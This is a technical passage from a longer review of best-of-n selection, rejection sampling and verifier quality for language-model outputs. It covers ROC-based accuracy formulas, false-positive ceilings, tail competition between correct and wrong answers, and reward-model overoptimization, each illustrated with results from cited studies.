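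$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}-\bar q]}_{\text{gain}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_{\max}-\bar q]}_{\text{candidate opportunity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_{\max}-q_{\text{chosen}}]}_{\text{selection loss}},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average over the candidates. Opportunity depends only on the candidates, while the loss also depends on the verifier. In the normal model, opportunity is $\sigma m_n$ and selection loss is $(1-\rho)\sigma m_n$, so both grow with $n$ in the same proportion.

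In their experiment, a simulated robot had to grasp a moving bottle, and a planner proposed several trajectories for each scene. A random trajectory succeeded 47.5% of the time. With a verifier choosing among 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, success rose to 57.5%, 63.9%, 66.9% and 68.8%. To estimate the opportunity, the researchers chose the best of 16 from the results of two trial runs of each trajectory and scored the choice on a third run, which gave 85.4%. So the opportunity at 16 candidates was about 38 points, of which the verifier gained 21 and lost 17. (The true opportunity is probably a bit larger, since two runs don't always identify the best trajectory.)

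A better verifier can recover some of that loss without any new candidates. The verifier above was trained on about 280 labelled grasps and about 2,500 more that another model had judged from recordings. With every candidate available, it reached 69.0%, compared with 59.6% for a verifier trained on the labelled grasps alone. Both chose from the same trajectories, so the entire 9.4-point difference is selection loss.

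### Damaging a verifier on purpose

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how quickly selection loss grows as a verifier gets worse. OLMo-2 1B, a very small open model, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou then chose one answer per question in three ways: with an exact answer checker, with the same checker after randomly reversing some of its verdicts, and with a check of only the answer's format.

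| Method of choosing | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample (base rate) | 20.9% | 0% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| Exact checker, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% | 44% |
| Exact checker, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Exact checker | 77.2% | 100% |

The exact checker's result equals coverage, since it finds a correct answer whenever the samples include one. The format check is nearly useless because most of this model's wrong answers have the right format too.

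The checker that is right 90% of the time loses a surprising 43% of the possible gain. Most of that loss probably comes from hard questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, which is 4.5% of all samples, and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 9.5%. If the system picks at random among accepted answers, it is right only 32% of the time, and more samples won't help once the checker has accepted at least one. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the system would pick a correct answer 90% of the time with the same checker.

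Hou's reversals are random and independent. A learned verifier is more likely to make the same mistake on many similar answers, so these percentages may not apply to it.

The result also doesn't carry over to training, where a verifier's scores serve as rewards. When Hou trained the model with 10% of the verdicts reversed, the model kept 91% of the improvement from exact rewards in one run and 106% in another. Training averages the errors over many samples instead of acting on a single winner, as selection does. Conversely, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can train a model arbitrarily slowly if its scores are too close together.

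### What the ROC curve determines

The 90% checker multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, because it accepts correct answers nine times as often as wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues extend this reasoning to any score. They prove that, for a single question, the accuracy of selection depends only on the model's base accuracy $p$ and the verifier's ROC curve on answers to that question. In their notation, $T$ is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

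The simplest case is rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a fixed threshold. It accepts each sample with probability $pT+(1-p)F$, so

$$\text{average samples}=\frac{1}{pT+(1-p)F},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

A stricter threshold lowers both $T$ and $F$. The cost goes up, and the accuracy depends on which of the two falls faster.

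Best-of-n has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve. Consider how a wrong answer can win. A given sample is wrong with probability $1-p$. If a share $F$ of wrong answers score above it, then so do a share $T(F)$ of correct ones, and another sample scores below it with probability $\psi(F)=(1-p)(1-F)+p(1-T(F))$. All $n-1$ others must do so. Since $F$ is uniform for a random wrong answer and any of the $n$ samples could be the winner,

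$$\text{accuracy}_n=1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1\psi(F)^{\,n-1}\,dF.$$

At $n=2$, this simplifies to a gain of $p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$, so the verifier affects the gain only through its AUROC. With a base accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.8, a second sample adds 15 percentage points. As $n$ grows, the integral depends increasingly on the strict end of the curve, near $F=0$. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%. Otherwise, if the curve is smooth and starts at zero, the odds of a correct answer approach the base odds multiplied by the curve's initial slope.

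When a model answers a question correctly half the time, the alarm score from the previous section puts half of the wrong answers at the bottom, and the clearance score puts half of the correct ones at the top. Both leave the rest in random order, and both again have an AUROC of 0.75.

| Samples | Best-of-n accuracy, alarm | Best-of-n accuracy, clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
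| 4 | 66.4% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 100.0% |

The alarm score was far better for a reviewer with a small budget because it is accurate about the worst answers, whereas best-of-n needs accuracy about the best ones.

### Rejection sampling at equal cost

In the same example, rejection sampling with the alarm score can discard answers in the bottom group and take the first one outside it. This gives 66.7% accuracy with an average of 1.33 samples, while best-of-2 gives 62.5%. With the clearance score, sampling until an answer falls in the top group takes four samples on average and is always right, while best-of-4 is right 78.9% of the time.

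Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve gets no steeper from left to right, or equivalently, a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Rejection sampling avoids two problems with best-of-n, which keeps sampling after it has found an excellent answer and has to accept the best of a poor batch. The two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows. This limit depends on the verifier, and rejection sampling gets close to it with fewer samples.

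The experiments used GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, with a small Qwen3 model writing the answers and two larger ones scoring them. Rejection sampling did better on both when there were few samples, and the gap disappeared as the number of samples increased. The theorem covers one question at a time, so these results add evidence that the advantage also holds on average over many questions.

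Rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and the compute it uses varies from question to question. It also needs a threshold, and one that suits easy questions may reject every answer to a hard one. In the maths experiments, the researchers stopped after 25 samples and counted the question as wrong if the verifier had accepted none of them.

Thresholds and best-of-n can be compared by how far they diverge from the original model as well as by how many samples they need. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, a threshold that accepts a tenth of the samples takes ten tries on average and beats a fresh sample 95% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10. But the threshold's divergence is 2.30, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. A looser threshold with a divergence of 1.40 beats a fresh sample only 87.7% of the time, so best-of-n is the better choice if the aim is to stay close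 to the original model.

### Predicting large $n$ from small $n$

Accuracy at 100 samples can't be reliably extrapolated from results at 1, 2 and 4. The alarm and clearance scores, for example, perform identically at $n=2$ but end up 33 points apart. Dorner and colleagues prove a much stronger result. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples up to which it has been measured, there are other verifiers that match those measurements as closely as one likes but whose accuracy eventually goes to zero or to 100%.

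This is possible because small batches rarely contain the answers that get selected from large ones. Suppose one answer in a million has a feature that earns the highest possible score. Only about one in 100,000 batches of ten will include such an answer, so these answers have no visible effect on best-of-10. A batch of ten million will almost certainly include one, and it will be selected. Accuracy then depends on whether such answers are correct.

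If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls as the number of samples $n$ grows. Accuracy at a small $n$ is therefore a lower bound on accuracy at larger $n$, but it doesn't give a useful upper bound. On GSM8K, for example, the two Qwen3 verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples but noticeably different accuracy with more.

The ROC curve itself is a better basis for prediction. For each of a handful of questions, the researchers scored 1,000 answers, estimated the curve and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. This requires many labelled answers, especially for large $n$, because the winner of best-of-100 typically comes from the top 1% of scores, which is only about ten of the 1,000 answers.

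### Making a score sharper

The alternative to drawing more samples is to improve the score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that reads two attempts at a task and gives each a whole-number score. These scores often tie. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, such a judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt at the same task.

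Their method reads the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible score and takes the average. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "4", the score is 4.9, and if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 4.6. A conventional judge would output 5 both times. The full score is the mean of this figure over several separate criteria $c$ and several repeated judgments $k$:

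$$\text{score}=\underset{c,\,k}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\sum_{g} v_g\,P_{ck}(g)\Big],$$

where $v_g$ is the numerical value of score level $g$ and $P_{ck}(g)$ is the probability that the judge gives to that level. The number of levels is the granularity of the scale.

A finer scale helped in comparing two attempts to speed up a database query without changing its output. Only one attempt included a proper check of its output. In 100 judgments on a scale of 1 to 5, the conventional judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same five levels gave the right answer 69 times, and a 20-level scale gave it 77 times.

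Across the benchmark, Kwok and colleagues measured how often the successful attempt got the higher score, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

- Increasing the granularity from 1 to 20 raised this figure from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Averaging 16 judgments instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repetition reduces random variation, but errors that the judge makes every time remain, so the later repeats added less.
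- For the third change, the judge considered separately whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the expected form and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

These improvements are modest. If the AUROCs were 77.5% and 74.7% for every task, the 16 judgments would increase the gain from selection by about 11%, according to the formula for two samples.

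In the final results, the verifier also missed much of the possible gain. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. A random attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the verifier's choice 86.5% and an oracle's 92.1%, so the verifier gained 3.4 of a possible 9.0 points, or about three more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software issues, the verifier chose among one attempt each from three different models. It raised accuracy from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while an oracle would have reached 84.4%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% on its own, so the verifier gained only 1.4 points over using that model alone. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated health records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

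The method needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair, then passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly with a single judgment, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

Comparing every pair of attempts also takes a lot of computation, because 20 attempts make 190 pairs. The researchers reduce the number with a tournament. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each attempt appears once in each position in the prompt, to cancel any preference for the first or second place. The tournament then compares every other attempt only with the leaders, which serve as reference points. In a test with 20 attempts per task, a random choice was right 52.6% of the time. Comparing every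 pair raised this to 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons in total, while a tournament with a single reference point reached 65.8% with 2,570.

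## Why more samples can stop helping or do harm

If expected quality rises steadily with the score, a larger $n$ gives a better answer, though perhaps only slightly. In practice, gains often level off much sooner than this suggests, and some turn into losses. A verifier that passes some wrong answers limits accuracy however many samples it checks. If wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones, the top-scoring answer in a large enough batch will usually be wrong. A learned reward can also be reliable on ordinary answers but badly wrong about the unusual ones that turn up only in large samples. These problems can look alike on a graph of accuracy against $n$, but they need different remedies.

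### A ceiling from false positives

Suppose a system samples programs until one passes a set of tests, then returns it. This is rejection sampling with a pass as the threshold. If every correct sample passes, the accuracy formula for rejection sampling simplifies to

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)F}.$$

With a base accuracy $p$ of 30% and a false-positive rate $F$ of 10%, the probability that a passing sample is correct is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%. The system needs 2.7 samples on average to get a pass, and allowing it to draw more would not raise the 81%, because the formula does not depend on the number of samples. Reaching 99% requires a much better verifier, with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. A proof checker has an $F$ of zero, so it puts no ceiling on accuracy. If it rejects some correct proofs, the system only has to draw more samples.

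The ceiling is lower for weaker models, even with the same tests. At a base accuracy of 10%, it falls to 53%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the passing programs against the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites. Each model wrote between 50 and 1,000 programs per exercise. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. In many cases, a weaker model's program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single untested program from GPT-4o, so resampling against these tests could never raise the weaker model's accuracy to GPT-4o's.

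Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. In 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounds them down passes the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails the larger suite. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models produce more such programs because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the formula predicts a similar pattern without this assumption, because a lower $p$ alone makes a larger share of the passing programs wrong.

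A score with few distinct values has a similar limit, because the system has to choose at random among the answers that share the top score. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a model rate candidate images from 1 to 10. Candidates tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and on roughly 30% of prompts the tie included at least 20 candidates. When many candidates already share the top score, generating more mostly makes the tie bigger.

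### When a wrong answer is worse than none

On a single question, a passing program is as likely to be correct if it is the fiftieth sample as if it is the first. Across a whole set of questions, though, late passes are less likely to be correct than early ones, because the model has already solved the easy questions and only the hard ones are left.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, with probability 0.87 per attempt, and hard tasks with probability 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following outcomes for successive attempts, as shares of all tasks.

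| Attempt | Tasks still without a pass | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should make at most two attempts. If the harm is twice the good, it should stop after one attempt and return nothing when that attempt fails the tests. If the harm is more than about five times the good, it should not make any attempts.

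Accuracy never falls in this model, but a graph of accuracy alone would hide the harm from more attempts. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks with a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, but the share with a wrong program that looks fine rises from 11% to 28%, and the share for which the system reports failure falls to zero.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly, using up to 200 real samples per HumanEval task. They gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the verifier, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a large enough penalty it was zero. At low penalties the models differed a lot. With more attempts, wrong passes increased sharply for Llama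 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, which could therefore use far more samples. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

A pass-or-fail verifier treats all passing answers alike, but a numerical score can still rank the top answers, so accuracy can either keep rising with $n$ or collapse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains this by comparing the top scores of correct and wrong answers. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, about $np$ of the $n$ samples are correct and $n(1-p)$ are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

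Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. For large $n$, the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. The difference between the means matters most when $n$ is small, but the square-root term grows with $n$, so the highest score eventually comes from the answers whose scores have the larger standard deviation. This gives four patterns as $n$ grows.

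| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers have the higher mean** | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| **Wrong answers have the higher mean** | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

The theory also covers other distributions. The AUROC still determines whether a second sample helps, while the extreme upper tails determine what happens at very large $n$.

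Even in the favorable cases, the error rate falls slowly as samples are added. If both spreads are 1, the means are 1 apart, and the model is right half the time, going from 100 samples to 10,000 reduces the error rate from about 6.5% to about 1.6%. An oracle would be almost certain to succeed with only 20 samples.

The top right case in the table is the treacherous one, because a test with a few samples shows only the improvement. To estimate where the trouble starts, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

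$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the turnover

$$n^\star=e^{g^2/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spread is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is $e^2$, or about 7. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, $n^\star$ is $e^8$, or about 3,000. Halving the difference in spread multiplies the exponent by four, so small errors in measuring the spreads can change $n^\star$ by a large factor.

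The turnover is also not the best number of samples, as the authors note. Accuracy may have been falling long before that point, where the two maxima meet and a correct answer wins only about half the time. Here is the accuracy in both examples, calculated by numerical integration for a model that is right half the time.

| Samples | Wrong-answer spread 1.5 ($n^\star\approx 7$) | Wrong-answer spread 1.25 ($n^\star\approx 3{,}000$) |
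|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 73% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 63% |

Accuracy peaks at about 5 samples in the first case and about 30 in the second. The estimate of 7 for the first case is close partly by luck, because $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overstates the maxima, which puts the meeting point too early. In the second case, the formula's estimate is 100 times too high. Yano and colleagues found good agreement between the turnover and the peak in their simulations, but these two examples show that the agreement depends on the numbers chosen.

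The peak comes early because a higher score stops indicating a better chance of being correct well before the maxima meet. With a wrong-answer spread of 1.5, and scores measured from the wrong answers' mean, an answer's chance of being correct rises with its score up to 1.8 and then falls. Above 3.5, an answer is less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

### The test on 2,878 sets of answers

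Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, MiniF2F (theorem proving) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-$n$ 1,000 times at each $n$.

Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, they had the higher mean but wrong answers had the wider spread, a combination that should eventually make best-of-n fail. Even so, average accuracy was still rising slowly at the largest budgets. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the problems where accuracy rose and then fell, it dropped from 15.7% to 4.9% with the same reward model.

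One explanation is that many of the predicted collapses lie far beyond 8,192 samples. For Llama 3 8B's answers to GSM8K, the Skywork model's scores had means of 6.4 and 2.5 and variances of 2.2 and 7.5, which puts the turnover at roughly 125. For answers to MATH from the much weaker Pythia 12B, the variances were 19 and 20, and the turnover is a number with hundreds of digits. (These are averages over whole datasets, so individual problems will differ.)

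Another explanation is that real scores are not normally distributed. On MATH with Pythia, the scores from several of the reward models passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality on fewer than half of the problems. Means and variances mostly describe the middle of a distribution, but the winner of best-of-8,192 comes from the top hundredth of a percent. The 71% is therefore better read as the share of cases with a warning sign than as the share that will fail.

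### Overoptimization of a learned reward

Many answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, and selecting among them can fail in the same way. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, was among the early papers to rank sampled answers with a trained verifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of overoptimization.

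Measuring true quality at large $n$ would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined its score as the true quality and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Best-of-n then selected answers by their proxy score, and the gold reward measured the quality of the selected answers.

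The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for best-of-n, which grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, this formula fitted the gold reward:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ measures how quickly overoptimization sets in. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The decline is very gradual in terms of samples. If the gain peaks at 150 samples, it reaches zero at around 25 million.

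The researchers chose the formula by trying several on data up to $n=1{,}000$, then used it to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$ before running that experiment. The results matched the prediction, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to old data. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gain from selection was smaller, but the divergence at the peak barely changed.

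The gold reward is a learned model with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes, and human raters could detect problems earlier. The experiment shows how a proxy fails relative to its own training signal, but it doesn't measure how well that signal reflects what people want.

### Why ordinary noise isn't enough

It is tempting to explain the fall by saying that the score is noisy and that selection picks out lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that this can't be the whole story. If the proxy is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normal, then

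$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \text{proxy}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(\text{proxy}-\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy}]\bigr).$$

When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, half of each extra point in the winning score is real improvement and half is error. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Drawing more samples lowers the winner's expected quality only if the scoring errors are of a different kind.

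Heavy-tailed errors in the scores are one possible reason. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose quality is normally distributed but the largest error among $n$ answers grows like $\sqrt n$. Going from 100 samples to a million makes the largest error about 100 times bigger, while the expected maximum quality rises only from 2.51 to 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. At very large $n$, the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest error. If errors are unrelated to quality, that answer's expected quality is just the average, so the gain falls back to zero.

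Selection does worse than a random pick only if the largest errors favor bad answers, as when a reward model gives high scores to long, confident nonsense. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that reward errors dominate among the highest scores, especially when the tails are heavy, and that penalizing divergence from the original model does not remove the problem. Yano and colleagues use the tail competition described earlier to qualify this argument. They reply that a heavy tail in the overall score distribution isn't harmful if it belongs to the correct answers.

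### One scorer, several tasks

Results don't always get worse as $n$ grows, at least at realistic sample counts. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, studied best-of-n as a way to improve language models trained only on openly licensed text. One of them, Comma-7B, answered 500 ordinary prompts, such as general questions and requests for stories, and Qwen2.5 7B chose among the answers. A third model compared the chosen answers with those of a fixed rival. Choosing from 2 samples raised the win rate by 4.1 points over a single sample, and the gain grew at every step, reaching 17.3 points with 64 samples. The comparison model was unreliable, often changing its verdict when the same two answers were shown in the opposite order, but the gain rose similarly with another judge, from 6.2 to 23.0 points. Increasing to 128 samples made no clear difference.

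Selecting answers with the same scorer gave quite different results on questions with definite answers. The table shows Comma-7B's accuracy on 500 TriviaQA trivia questions and 500 GSM8K maths problems, when the scorer chose the answer and when a majority vote among the same answers did.

| Samples | TriviaQA, scorer | TriviaQA, vote | GSM8K, scorer | GSM8K, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
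| 4 | 28.4% | 30.0% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 24.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 26.6% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 54.2% |

On TriviaQA, the scorer's choice was worse than a single sample once there were 8 or more samples to choose from. The evidence for real harm is modest, since only the loss at 16 samples was clearly larger than chance variation. But the scorer certainly didn't help, while voting did, so there were good answers among the samples. A scorer with 14 billion parameters removed the decline and one with 72 billion turned it into an improvement, which suggests that the problem was the original scorer's lack of knowledge. Selection by a reward model also eventually reduced accuracy on questions about news articles as the number of samples grew.

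Whether selection helps can depend on which quality one measures in the same answers. In another of Vijayavallabh's experiments, a smaller model wrote 64 drafts of each of 150 biographies. An automatic fact-checker confirmed 6.1% of the claims in the average draft and 4.3% in the draft that the scorer chose. In the most accurate draft of the 64, it confirmed 50.5% on average, or 24% excluding drafts with fewer than five claims. Selection from the same 64-draft pools had raised the win rate over the full set of prompts by about 10 points, so the scorer was finding answers that read better rather than ones with more accurate facts.

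### Stopping early

Using a smaller $n$ can avoid the fall at large $n$, but it is hard to tell when to stop sampling without knowing which answers are correct.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the scores. After each new sample, it fits two overlapping normal curves to all the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule calculates the turnover $n^\star$ and stops sampling once the number of samples exceeds it, with a minimum of 32 samples. The fitting takes little compute, and each avoided sample saves the work of generating and scoring it.

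With a limit of 8,192 samples, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the compute with four reward models. Overall accuracy barely changed for three of them and rose from 34.3% to 35.0% for the fourth. At intermediate limits, the rule often lowered accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. On the problems where accuracy rises and then falls, the rule raised the fourth model's accuracy at the limit from 5.7% to 11.6%, but always stopping at 32 samples would have given 19.0%. The late turnover is a likely reason, since a rule that waits for the maxima to meet will usually miss the peak.

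The rule also mislabels the curves when wrong answers have a higher mean score and correct answers have a wider spread. It may then stop just before accuracy recovers. This combination of mean and spread occurred in 1.4% of cases.

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to stop early. Vijayavallabh set the threshold so that about a quarter of first answers would pass. This took 6.8 samples on average and did about as well as always taking 7, but clearly worse than taking 64. A stricter threshold used 17.4 samples and gave no clear advantage over a fixed 17. So stopping early used fewer samples than taking 64, but choosing a smaller $n$ in advance worked about as well.

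### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach keeps the large batch and distrusts the strange answers in it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations for ordinary answers. On answers like those it has seen, the prediction is accurate. On unusual ones it tends to be poor, so the size of its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. Their method subtracts that error from the reward:

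$$\text{adjusted score}=\hat r-\lambda\,\lVert \text{predicted}-\text{actual activations}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The approach is pessimistic in the sense that it assumes the worst about answers the reward model may not understand.

The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder maths problems from MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.2 3B generated the answers. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples and with the best sample count up to 512.

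| Selection by | GSM8K, peak / 512 | MATH-500, peak / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. This supports the penalty but suggests the reward model was very poor, so it is hard to say how much the method would add to a decent reward model.

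What counts as "familiar" is also unclear. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The adjusted score ranked it 996th. If many failures at large $n$ are answers in the wrong format, a method that favors the usual format will recover a lot of accuracy without evaluating the reasoning any better. Where answers are less uniform, the same method would penalize a correct but unusual answer as much as a bad one.

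The predictor needs sample answers but no labels, so its training data are easy to collect. At selection time, it adds two neural network passes per answer, which can run in parallel and take about as much computation as the original scoring. A larger predictor reproduced the activations more accurately but made selection less accurate, probably because it could also predict the activations for strange answers.

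### Taking the most common winner

Best-of-n returns the single highest-scoring answer, so one wrong answer with an unusually high score can ruin the result. *Majority of the Bests* makes the choice less dependent on one sample by bootstrapping, which means resampling existing data. The method repeatedly draws random batches from the answers it has already scored, finds the highest-scoring answer in each batch, and returns the final answer that wins most often.

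Suppose a system has 100 scored solutions to a maths problem. The top one is wrong, and the next nine give the correct answer, 12. Best-of-100 returns the wrong answer. If the system instead draws batches of ten, with replacement, the top solution appears in only 9.6% of them. In another 56%, the highest-scoring solution is one of the nine correct ones, so the method returns 12.

The method did better than best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. Resampling reuses the existing answers and scores, so it adds little computation compared with generating the batch. The method works only for tasks with a short final answer that different solutions can share. It also assumes that the correct answer wins more often than any other, though not necessarily more than half the time. If the reward model consistently scores one particular wrong answer highest, that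 answer still wins the vote.

### Choosing $n$ for the win rate

Whether best-of-n is optimal in theory depends partly on the goal. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it is not the best possible method for maximizing expected reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead consider the win rate, the probability that people (or another judge) prefer the chosen answer to a comparison answer. They prove that best-of-n is optimal for this goal, both in the result and in the number of samples it takes, if $n$ is well tuned and the reward model usually agrees with the true preferences about pairs of ordinary answers.

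The two results use different goals and different assumptions about the reward model. Expected reward depends on how good or bad the chosen answer is, so one very bad answer can outweigh many small improvements, whereas win rate counts that answer as a single loss, the same as a slightly worse one. A reward model that orders nearly all pairs correctly can therefore guarantee a good win rate but not a good expected reward. The two goals coincide when answers are either right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues also found well-tuned best-of-n to be optimal in that case.

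The number of samples has to be tuned, because even a reward model that makes few errors can do harm when it picks from too many. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst 0.1% of them. It misranks only about 0.2% of pairs, so the flaw would barely show in an ordinary accuracy test. The probability that a batch of $n$ contains none of the bad answers is $0.999^n$, and the winner of such a batch beats a fresh sample with probability $n/(n+1)$. Multiplying the two gives a win rate of 90% with 10 samples, 94% with about 30, 90% again with 100, and 37% with 1,000.

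Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that limits this damage by penalizing answers that are unlikely under the original model. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the variant is optimal for the win rate and does not get worse as $n$ grows. Users then have to choose a penalty that suits the task instead of choosing $n$.

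## Ranking answers for human review

Human review starts with the lowest-scored answers, whereas best-of-n selects the highest-scored one. Gulati and Wunder test this use of scores directly by comparing two scores on the same answers with the same number of reviews.

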